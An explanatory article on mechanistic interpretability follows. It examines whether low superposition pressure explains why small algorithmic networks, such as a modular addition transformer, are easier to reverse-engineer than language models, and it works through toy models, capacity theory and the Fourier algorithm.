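# Low superposition pressure as an explanation of readable algorithmic networks

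## Small algorithmic networks and the argument from spare dimensions

A neural network computes its answers using thousands or billions of numbers called weights, which are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses these weights, and the intermediate values they produce, to try to work out what procedure the network follows. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls this reverse engineering and describes the aim as a complete specification of the computation, ideally as explicit as pseudocode.

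The most complete results so far come from small networks trained on small tasks. An algorithmic network is trained from scratch on a single exactly defined task, such as sorting a list, reversing it, or modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned addition modulo 113. It was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. They found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle, added the angles using trigonometric identities, and converted the total back into a number.

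Researchers have not had the same success with large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes mechanistic explanations of such models as often incomplete and hard to scale. One explanation for the contrast is that a small algorithmic network has enough dimensions to represent everything it needs separately, while a language model has to represent far more things in each layer than the layer has dimensions. Testing that idea requires a few definitions.

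### Features, dimensions and neurons

A layer of width 128 produces a list of 128 numbers, its activations, at each position of the input. That list is a point in a 128-dimensional space. A direction in the space is a fixed set of weights, one for each number, and reading a direction means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

A feature is a property of the input, or of an intermediate result, that the network represents and uses. In a language model, one feature could be that a token (a word or piece of a word) is Python code. The cosine of an angle is a feature in the modular addition network. Most of the field assumes that features correspond to directions, so that the activation along a feature's direction gives its strength. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

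Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022): any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but acknowledged that it is slightly circular. If a feature is whatever gets its own neuron given enough room, then the claim that features get their own neurons given enough room is true by definition, whereas a looser definition leaves it open to test.

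Neurons are the hidden units of a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes differ from all other directions in the layer, and this encourages features to line up with them. The residual stream is the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, and every component reads from it and adds to it. No nonlinearity acts on its individual axes, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing what the network computes. One can still look for meaningful directions in the residual stream, but there is no particular reason to expect its axes to be meaningful.

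A neuron or direction is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda's example of a polysemantic neuron is one that fires for pictures of dice and pictures of poets. He notes that people use the terms loosely, and would usually still call a neuron monosemantic if it fires very strongly for one thing and faintly for others.

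### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Take a layer with two dimensions and three features, and point the features' directions 120° apart:

- feature 1 at (1, 0)
- feature 2 at (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 at (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores an input by adding up the directions of whichever features are active. Reading each direction back gives the following.

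| Active features | Stored point | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong values are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another. When only one feature is active, a ReLU on the readings removes the error, because both wrong values are negative. When two are active, each reads at half its true value. When all three are active, they cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active. Interference can also make a reading too high. *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through a version with five features whose directions are 72° apart, where two neighbouring features active together each read 1.31 instead of 1.

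Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely the features are active. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1% of the inputs that activate at least one feature activate two or more. If each is active on half of inputs, then half of all inputs activate two or more. The number of features, their sparsity, their importance to the task and the width of the layer together determine the superposition pressure, which is how much the network would lower its loss (its training error) by letting features share dimensions.

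If the two axes in the three-feature picture are neurons, the horizontal neuron rises with feature 1 and falls with the other two, while the vertical neuron rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. Both are polysemantic, and they have to be, because two neurons are too few for each of the three features to have its own. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. If the same layer has just two features, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), their directions are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other, yet each neuron responds to both. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition in terms of feature directions, not neurons. The definition also requires that some decoder from a stated class can recover each feature to a stated accuracy, since overlap that nothing can undo is lost information.

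### The argument in five premises

With these terms the explanation from spare room becomes an argument that one can check a step at a time.

1. An algorithmic task needs few features.
2. The network has at least that many dimensions.
3. Given the room, training gives each feature its own direction.
4. Separate directions are what make a network readable.
5. In pretrained models (networks trained on broad data, here usually language models) features outnumber dimensions, and this is the main obstacle to reading them.

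A finding from a small network therefore carries over to a pretrained model only if it still holds when features have overlapping directions. Even a finding that meets this condition could fail in a language model because of the model's depth, or because natural text has no tidy algorithm behind it.

The full argument is a reconstruction. Several authors hold parts of it, but no work discussed here states all of it. Neel Nanda, who did much of the work on modular addition, comes closest. Introducing algorithmic problems to newcomers, Nanda called them interpretability "on easy mode" for three reasons: the network has one task, the researcher knows the ground truth about the data and the best solution, and the network is tiny. Nanda did not mention superposition among these reasons, or in a later review of Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the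 write-up that preceded the 2023 paper. That review attributes the unusual ease of the work to a small model and a clean algorithmic task. Nanda also used the phrase "easy mode" in a companion piece about superposition, for the case where every feature has its own neuron. Together, the two uses supply most of the argument, but Nanda does not connect them there.

Nanda's glossary says that problems with many sparse, unimportant features will show significant superposition, which is roughly the converse of the first two premises. It takes a further step to say that algorithmic tasks are the opposite kind of problem and so show little. *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, a note that accompanied Google Research's *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, says this explicitly about one network. It states that an MLP with a single hidden layer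 that has properly learned modular addition contains no superposition.

The theoretical source for the claim that spare room leads to separate directions is Elhage and colleagues. They asked why neurons that each represent a single feature are common in some models and tasks and extremely rare in others. Their explanation was that the nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons, while superposition works against this. In their toy model, which had five features and only two dimensions, features that were active most of the time did not share dimensions. The two most important features got a dimension each, and the other three were not represented. Features can therefore be represented separately even without spare room, so the pressure to share matters as well as the number of features and dimensions. Barez and colleagues say that features *can* align with neurons when they do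 not outnumber them, which is weaker than saying that they will. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Bereska and Gavves give the plainest statement of the link from separate directions to readability. They write that if every neuron were monosemantic, interpreting a whole network would be as tractable as characterising its neurons and their connections. I think the Google note is the best available reason for caution about this, and it comes from a case that should favour the argument.

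Many people had looked at the problem over 18 months, and working out the construction still "wasn't trivial", even though the network had no superposition and was about as simple as networks get. Giving features separate directions may help a lot, but may not be enough to make a network readable.

The last premise has the widest support, at least for its first half. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that language models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose width is orders of magnitude smaller. Such feature counts depend on the extraction method, however. Barez and colleagues warn that these methods can return interpretable features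 even where there is no superposition, and they describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

The claim that superposition is the *main* obstacle is stronger, and it rests more on researchers' experience. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) first presented the modular addition algorithm, which "fits on one slide", and then turned to superposition as the problem to solve in language models. He mentioned a project on how models recall facts that had failed because of it.

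Nanda is also cautious about how much we can learn from small networks. In the piece on algorithmic problems, Nanda ranks them below several other kinds of interpretability work, and guesses that none of the trigonometry from modular addition will generalise, though some insights and the general approach will. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda said that whether insights from small models hold at scale was an empirical question without much data. The main evidence was the induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated text that researchers found in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

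### Other reasons a small network might be readable

Spare dimensions are one of several possible reasons these networks are readable. Nanda and Lieberum trained their network with strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights, and kept training long after it had memorised its examples. Weight decay and long training may therefore explain the clean result as much as spare dimensions do. Researchers also picked tasks that looked likely to have a neat solution, and they knew the right answer to every input in advance, which makes a wrong interpretation easy to catch.

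These causes can work together. Weight decay might help give features separate directions, which would make it part of the argument from spare dimensions rather than an alternative to it. To separate the causes, an experiment has to change the number of dimensions, or the number of features the network must represent, while keeping the training procedure fixed.

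## What makes features share dimensions

The simplest experiment of that kind leaves out the task. Elhage and colleagues made up lists of features, trained a tiny network to compress each list through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, and examined which features the network kept and how it arranged them. They set the number of features, their sparsity, their importance and the width of the layer, so they could vary one while holding the others fixed.

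### The toy model step by step

The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. It stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Each number is independently set to zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

1. It compresses the list: h = Wx. W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, where m is the width of the narrow layer. Column i is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature.
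2. It reads every feature back along its own direction: Wᵀh = WᵀWx, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap between directions i and j. Perfect reading needs ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and a layer of width m allows that for at most m features.
3. It adds a constant to each reading and applies a ReLU, which gives the output x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). A positive constant lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store. A negative one pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

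The loss is squared error weighted by importance, L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs. Training adjusts W and b to lower it.

Without the ReLU, sharing never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result about linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like the sum of two terms:

- Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)², which falls as the network stores more features at full length
- Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j, which rises with every overlap

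The best linear network stores the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. The ReLU changes the second term, because negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, as in the three-feature example. Very sparse inputs rarely have more than one active feature, so a network with negative overlaps avoids most of the loss from interference.

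In the network described earlier, with five features and two dimensions, features began to share dimensions as they became sparser. At 80% sparsity, the network stored the four most important features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a larger version, with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions until the data became very sparse.

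### A sharp change between three outcomes

A feature in this model can go unrepresented, get its own dimension or share one. To map where each outcome occurs, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often each feature was active from always to 1% of the time. They trained ten networks at each setting.

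The boundaries between the outcomes were sharp, and "Toy Models of Superposition" called the pattern a phase change, by analogy with ice and water. With two features and one dimension, there are three natural sets of weights: [1, 0] keeps the first feature, [0, 1] keeps the second, and [1, −1] stores the two in opposite directions. Each set has its own loss curve as sparsity changes. The best set switches where two curves cross, and the new weights are far from the old ones.

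The following simple hand calculation of one such crossing is this reference's own. It assumes two equally important features, each independently active with probability p and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active.

If the network keeps only one of the two features, that feature has no error. The best constant guess for the other is its mean, p/2, so its expected squared error is its variance. Its mean square is p/3, which makes that error p/3 − p²/4.

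The layer can store the two features in opposite directions, as x₁ − x₂, with outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are right. If both are active, the output for the larger feature is the difference between the two values and the other output is zero, so each is wrong by the smaller value. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², which makes the expected total squared error p²/3.

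| Probability of being active | Cost of keeping one | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 0.9 | 0.0975 | 0.2700 |

Sharing a dimension between two features produces less loss than dropping one of them when the probability p that a feature is active is below 4/7. When features are active 5% of the time, dropping one produces about 19 times as much loss as sharing. When they are active 90% of the time, sharing produces nearly three times as much loss as dropping one.

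The exact threshold depends on the setup. Shi and colleagues made the same comparison for features that are either on or off, with the dropped feature read as zero, and found that sharing is better below 1/2. If the network outputs the dropped feature's mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3.

The network can also use the single dimension to store the sum of the two features and output half of it for each. Each output is then wrong by half the difference between the features, and the total loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature. This complicates the account of dense features. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without the constants b, and found this solution when features are dense and both important, with nearly equal weights for the two. McGrath called this the "confused feature"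 regime.

A blend like this is no better than keeping one feature. Neither feature can be recovered from it accurately, so it fails the recovery condition in Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, but it doesn't help an interpretability researcher either. Density removes the benefit of sharing, but a dense feature gets a dimension to itself because of a difference in importance. In the two-term formula for the linear network, even a slight difference breaks the tie in favour of keeping the more important feature whole.

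### Room and density

Superposition pressure can therefore be low for two reasons. First, if features do not outnumber dimensions, the network can put them all at right angles and read each one perfectly, so sharing dimensions has no benefit at any level of sparsity. Second, if features are active together on most inputs, storing an extra one does more damage than leaving it out, even when features outnumber dimensions several times over.

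The usual argument about algorithmic networks is based only on whether they have enough dimensions for their features. Its first two premises cover the number of features and the number of dimensions, but not how often the features are active. Nanda's remark that many sparse, unimportant features lead to superposition is more complete because it includes sparsity.

The two explanations predict different things. A network with room represents every feature without error from interference, while a toy network protected from superposition by density is missing some features and has error from their absence. Narrowing the layer should make features overlap if they are sparse and only room kept them apart. If they are dense, the network should lose features instead and perform worse. An algorithmic network that needs every feature to get the right answers would then have to find a method that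 uses fewer, or fail.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether features share dimensions when there is room for all of them, using a replication of the toy model with 20 dimensions and equally important features. With 20 features, each had its own dimension at all seven sparsity levels, and the loss was close to zero. In Bal's first run, which lasted 1,500 steps, about 8% of features appeared to share dimensions at 95% sparsity, and about 82% at 99% sparsity. The network learns rare features slowly because they appear in few training batches, and the sharing disappeared when Bal trained for 8,000 steps.

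The toy model describes where the loss is lowest, but training does not always get there. Even when a network has more than enough dimensions for its features, unfinished training can be mistaken for superposition, and neurons can end up polysemantic because of how the network was initialised.

### Dividing a fixed number of dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the width of a layer as a budget. They defined the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

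Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. If two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, each has capacity 1/2. Three features 120° apart in a plane each have capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions they share. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its width. Elhage and colleagues called this quantity "feature dimensionality" and found that trained networks tended toward particular values, such as 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons.

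Training then has to split the capacity budget among the features. At the best split, features that share dimensions all have the same marginal benefit, meaning that giving any of them a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from one to another. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this common level once it has one, and gets nothing if its marginal benefit starts below that level.

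Whether any features end up in the middle depends on how the benefit changes as capacity grows. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network whose job is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. With features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², with the second sum over pairs i ≠ j

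The first term penalizes giving features the wrong weight or leaving them out, and the second penalizes interference. The number k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature. It is large when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, and it is 3 for a bell curve. At k = 3 the two terms have equal weight. Above 3, the first term has more weight, extra capacity has diminishing returns, and it is better to spread dimensions across several features. At 3 or below, the best split gives the most important features one dimension each and the rest none.

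A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when it is nonzero, has kurtosis 9/(5p). This is above 3 when p is below 0.6, which is close to the 4/7 in the two-feature calculation. I wouldn't read much into that closeness, since the networks perform different tasks. The more useful similarity is that both have a threshold, and features share dimensions when they are sparser than that threshold.

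Kurtosis also gives a quick test of whether the features in the modular addition network would share dimensions. The cosine of a uniformly distributed angle has an average square of 1/2 and an average fourth power of 3/8, so its kurtosis is (3/8)/(1/2)² = 1.5. The product of two such cosines, with independent angles, has a kurtosis of 1.5² = 2.25. Both values are well below 3, so in Scherlis and colleagues' model these features would not share dimensions even if the network had too few. The absence of superposition in such a network therefore would not show that having enough dimensions was the reason.

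In the replication, Bal trained 40, 80 and 160 features in the same 20 dimensions. At 80% sparsity and above, no feature had its own dimension, as the theory predicts. Bal reports that when features were always active, every one had its own dimension, which is impossible with more than 20 features. Bal's formula, as printed, has Wᵢ·Wᵢ in the numerator, where the capacity formula has its square. As Bal points out, this gives a score of 1 to features that the network has almost dropped. It also gives a score of 1 to both halves of the blend described above, where the true capacity is 1/2. The result fits the claim that dense features gain nothing from extra packing, but it is not evidence that they end up separate.

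How features share dimensions also depends on the network. In Elhage and colleagues' model, features often fell into small groups and interfered only with others in their group, whereas in Scherlis and colleagues' model, all the sharing features formed one large group. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Superposition* that trained toy models like Elhage and colleagues' use nearly all of their capacity, and that their features spread evenly within separate subspaces. Small groups are easier to interpret because, with suitable axes, each axis mixes only a few features.

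### Why there are so many nearly orthogonal directions

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can fit far more if small overlaps are acceptable.

The overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is a sum of m small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√m. That is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred and 0.01 in ten thousand, where a typical pair is within about half a degree of a right angle. In 1,000 dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than 0.2 is below about four in a billion, so there must be a set of at least 20,000 directions in which no pair does. Doubling the width roughly squares this estimate, to more than 400 million in 2,000 dimensions.

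Interference from active features adds up, so even a wide layer can tolerate only a limited number of features being active at the same time. If ten features are active in a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the interference when reading another feature is typically about √(10/1,000), or 0.1. If 1,000 are active, it is about 1, as large as the signal itself.

Elhage and colleagues made a related point using compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, adding features raises the number active at once. The number of features a layer can hold then grows only in proportion to its width, with a multiplier that depends on sparsity.

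### What the newer theory proves

When features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound on this overlap. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m, counting each pair in both orders. For three vectors in a plane, the minimum is 1.5, which they reach when spaced 120° apart. When n equals m, the bound is zero because there is room for all the vectors to be perpendicular to each other.

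Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved how many simultaneously active features the toy model can handle. They made every feature either on or off, and asked whether ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the features that are on. For suitably spread directions and random inputs, this works with high probability when the number of active features is well below m/log n. If it has to work for every possible combination of active features, the limit is only about √m.

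One of the paper's examples shows where the gap comes from. It has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every pair of directions overlaps by exactly 1/7 or −1/7. With three features active, an inactive feature's reading is at most 3/7 and an active one's is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a cut-off between the two always separates them. With four active, the worst readings are 4/7 on both sides, so no cut-off is guaranteed to separate them. This worst case can occur but is uncommon. The paper also gives an input with six active features that the network recovers perfectly, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

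The width a layer needs also depends on how its features are read. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Garg and colleagues on the width needed to recover every combination of k active features. This width grows nearly as fast as k² for a single linear map, but only in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor, for a procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations. A simple linear reading can therefore miss features that are present in a layer and recoverable in principle.

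These results take the directions as given. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied which features training stores when there are very many. They used 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average. In narrow layers the features split into a stored group and a dropped group, although all had the same statistics. As the layer widened, the stored group grew until it included every feature. The width at which this happens grows like E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. In their setting this is about 265, up to a constant factor, which is far below 10,000.

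The reason is the same trade-off as in the two-feature example, on a larger scale. The loss from dropping a feature does not depend on the width, and their formula for it is the same p/3 − p²/4, multiplied by four because their features range up to 2. The loss from storing every feature falls as the layer gets wider and rises roughly with the square of the number of active features. Below the critical width, dropping some features gives a lower loss than storing them all. Even there, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, so with data this sparse, features shared dimensions at every width they report.

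### Where algorithmic networks break the assumptions

All of these models have a simpler task than a network that does arithmetic. In the toy model, the loss measures how well the network reconstructs each feature, so each one contributes to the loss separately. The loss of a modular addition network depends only on the final answer, so the importance of a feature depends on what else the network stores. For example, cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, so the cosines are of little use without the sines. The capacity account assumes that each feature has a fixed importance, so its rule does not apply directly to modular addition.

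An algorithmic network's features also depend on the method it learns. The toy network is given a list of features and must store as much of it as it can, whereas a network trained on addition could learn a method that needs fewer intermediate results. The addition network also only has to give the right answer the highest score, so it may tolerate interference that a squared-error loss would penalize.

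Scherlis and colleagues' model partly addresses this objection because its network computes something instead of reconstructing its input. They trained versions with ReLU and GELU nonlinearities and found the same general pattern in both. Dense features got either a whole dimension or none, while sparse features shared dimensions. But each feature contributes separately to the network's output, and computing several interacting results on shared dimensions has further requirements.

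The other assumption that fails is that features are independent. The capacity result, the large-scale result of Guo and colleagues and the random-input theorem all rely on it. Elhage and colleagues found that dependence between features can make them either less or more likely to share dimensions. When they trained a network on two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, with all the features in a set active together, it stored the features within each set nearly at right angles, and the two sets overlapped. When only one feature in a set could be active at a time, the network tended to store them in opposite directions.

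Modular addition has both kinds of dependence. Its intermediate results are all in use on every input, which should favour keeping them apart. The possible values of each input exclude one another, since a number cannot be both 5 and 6, so they can share dimensions very easily. A network could place all 113 numbers around a circle in two dimensions without interference, because only one number is active at each input position. One could describe that circle as 113 features sharing two dimensions, or as two features, a cosine and a sine, with a dimension each. Checking the first two premises of the argument requires choosing between these descriptions.

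## How many features and dimensions modular addition uses

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has 113 possible input numbers and a residual stream of width 128. It could give each number its own dimension or place the numbers on a few circles, and either way some dimensions would be left over. The first two premises therefore hold at the input under both descriptions of the features. Further into the network, the number of features depends on how the network adds.

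### Addition by rotation

The network reads a, b and an equals sign. An attention layer moves information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. An MLP layer with 512 neurons then processes this information, and the network outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers c.

Here w stands for 2πk/113, where the whole number k is a frequency. Adding one to a increases the angle wa by k/113 of a full circle. The algorithm has four steps.

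1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) at a few frequencies, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c.
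4. The output weights also add up the results for the different frequencies.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so a single frequency is enough to rank that answer first, but its margin over the closest wrong answer is tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two cosines puts it far below the right answer. The trained network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, their sum separates the right answer from the wrong ones much more clearly than a single cosine does.

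| Error in c | Score from frequency 14 | Sum over five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

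### Counting the dimensions

Each frequency takes two directions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, so five frequencies take ten of the embedding's 128 dimensions. The embedding also contained a sixth frequency, which the rest of the network hardly used. Frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same waves apart from a sign, so there are only 56 distinct frequencies. All 56 would take 112 directions, which would still fit in 128 dimensions.

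The residual stream is most crowded at the equals sign, where it has to carry information about both numbers. Keeping separate waves for a and b would take 20 directions for five frequencies and 224 for all 56, which is too many. Adding the two numbers' waves together reduces these counts to 10 and 112. This loses nothing required for the task, since a + b = b + a. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks whose neurons receive only such a sum, and the networks learned the task.

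The output weights read cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) from the 512 neurons, so the five frequencies again use ten directions. Nanda and colleagues found that these ten directions reproduced the map from neurons to scores with an error below 0.55% of its size. Keeping only the neurons' activity along these directions halved the loss, while removing that activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

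A more generous count includes the terms used in the calculation. Each frequency has eight terms, made up of two waves for a, two for b and the four products of a wave for a with a wave for b. The trained network's five frequencies give 40 terms, which need about 8% of the MLP layer's 512 dimensions. All 56 frequencies would give 448 terms, still fewer than 512.

### What a single-frequency neuron represents

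Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with a formula made of waves and products of waves at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, the formula explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 neurons did not fit a single frequency this well, so describing the layer as one frequency per neuron is approximate.

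Whether such a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on how one describes its input. A neuron tuned to frequency 42 rises and falls about every 2.7 numbers, so it responds strongly to dozens of numbers that have nothing obvious in common. Someone looking for neurons that each detect one number, such as 5, would call it polysemantic. The pattern becomes simple only after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 values as a sum of waves. The need for this transform was not obvious, even though the network had enough dimensions for its features.

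Even after the transform, a single-frequency neuron mixes several of the eight sine and cosine terms at its frequency. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes transformer neurons that combine separate waves for a and b with a wave for their sum, all at the same frequency. If each wave is a feature, these neurons are polysemantic, but that does not imply superposition, because a group of neurons can still represent the waves in orthogonal directions.

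The 433 neurons serve five frequencies, an average of 87 each. This is redundancy, the opposite of sharing: many neurons represent a few features. It has a function, because a neuron cannot multiply two waves cleanly. The theory is easiest to follow with a neuron that squares its input in place of one with a ReLU. Suppose it receives cos(wa+α) + cos(wb+β), where α and β are phases, meaning shifts along the wave. The square contains

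2cos(wa+α)cos(wb+β) = cos(w(a+b)+α+β) + cos(w(a−b)+α−β)

Of the terms in the square, the network needs only the wave in a + b. The others are a wave in a − b, waves in 2a and 2b, and a constant. If the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc+α+β), multiplying it by the useful wave gives ½cos(w(a+b−c)) plus a term that depends on the phases. Averaging over many neurons with evenly spread phases cancels every term that depends on the phases and leaves the cosine that peaks at the right answer.

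He and colleagues observed a version of this in a network with 512 ReLU neurons that adds modulo 23. Each neuron had one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies, with about 47 neurons per frequency. Within each frequency, the phases were distributed nearly uniformly. He and colleagues compare the cancellation to a majority vote.

How much redundancy a network needs depends on its nonlinearity. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that two neurons can add any fixed quantity of numbers exactly if they apply a sine instead of a ReLU. A ReLU network needs more neurons to add more numbers.

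### The task does not fix the number of frequencies

A single frequency, with its two directions, is enough to give the right answer the highest score. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with any nonzero frequencies and random phases add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer widens. The number of frequencies that a trained network uses must therefore depend partly on its training.

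In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, four other runs with the same set-up but different random starting weights ended with three or four frequencies. A run that trained on 80% of all pairs ended with two. With dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, the number ranged from five to nine. The number of frequencies also depends on the learning rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that added modulo 31 needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to keep 95% of their accuracy when trained with ordinary backpropagation, and 9.3 with an alternative rule called DFC.

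Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which solution training should prefer. Their answer uses the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one, on the input where this gap is smallest. Larger weights always stretch the gap, so the comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. For a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, they proved that when there are at least 4(p−1) neurons, where p is the modulus, every solution with the largest possible margin has two properties:

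- each neuron uses exactly one frequency
- every frequency has at least one neuron

The first property holds because a neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to the sum, over frequencies, of the product û · v̂ · ŵ. These three numbers are the strengths of that frequency in the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer. If the weights contain only one frequency, with each strength equal to 1, the sum is 1. If the same total of squared weights is split evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the sum is 0.71 and the neuron contributes 29% less.

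This proof bears on the third premise, that training gives features separate directions when there is room. In the proof, neurons specialise because concentrated weights produce a larger margin, rather than because mixing would cause interference when the features are read back. Room still matters because the theorem assumes a wide layer. For p = 113, it requires 448 neurons, or eight for each of the 56 frequencies.

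Nanda and colleagues' network has 512 neurons and uses five frequencies. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers a different network, without attention or ReLUs, and a different penalty, on the cube of each neuron's weight norm. The number of directions used for the same task can vary widely, from ten in Nanda and colleagues' trained network to 112 in the largest-margin solution for the theorem's network.

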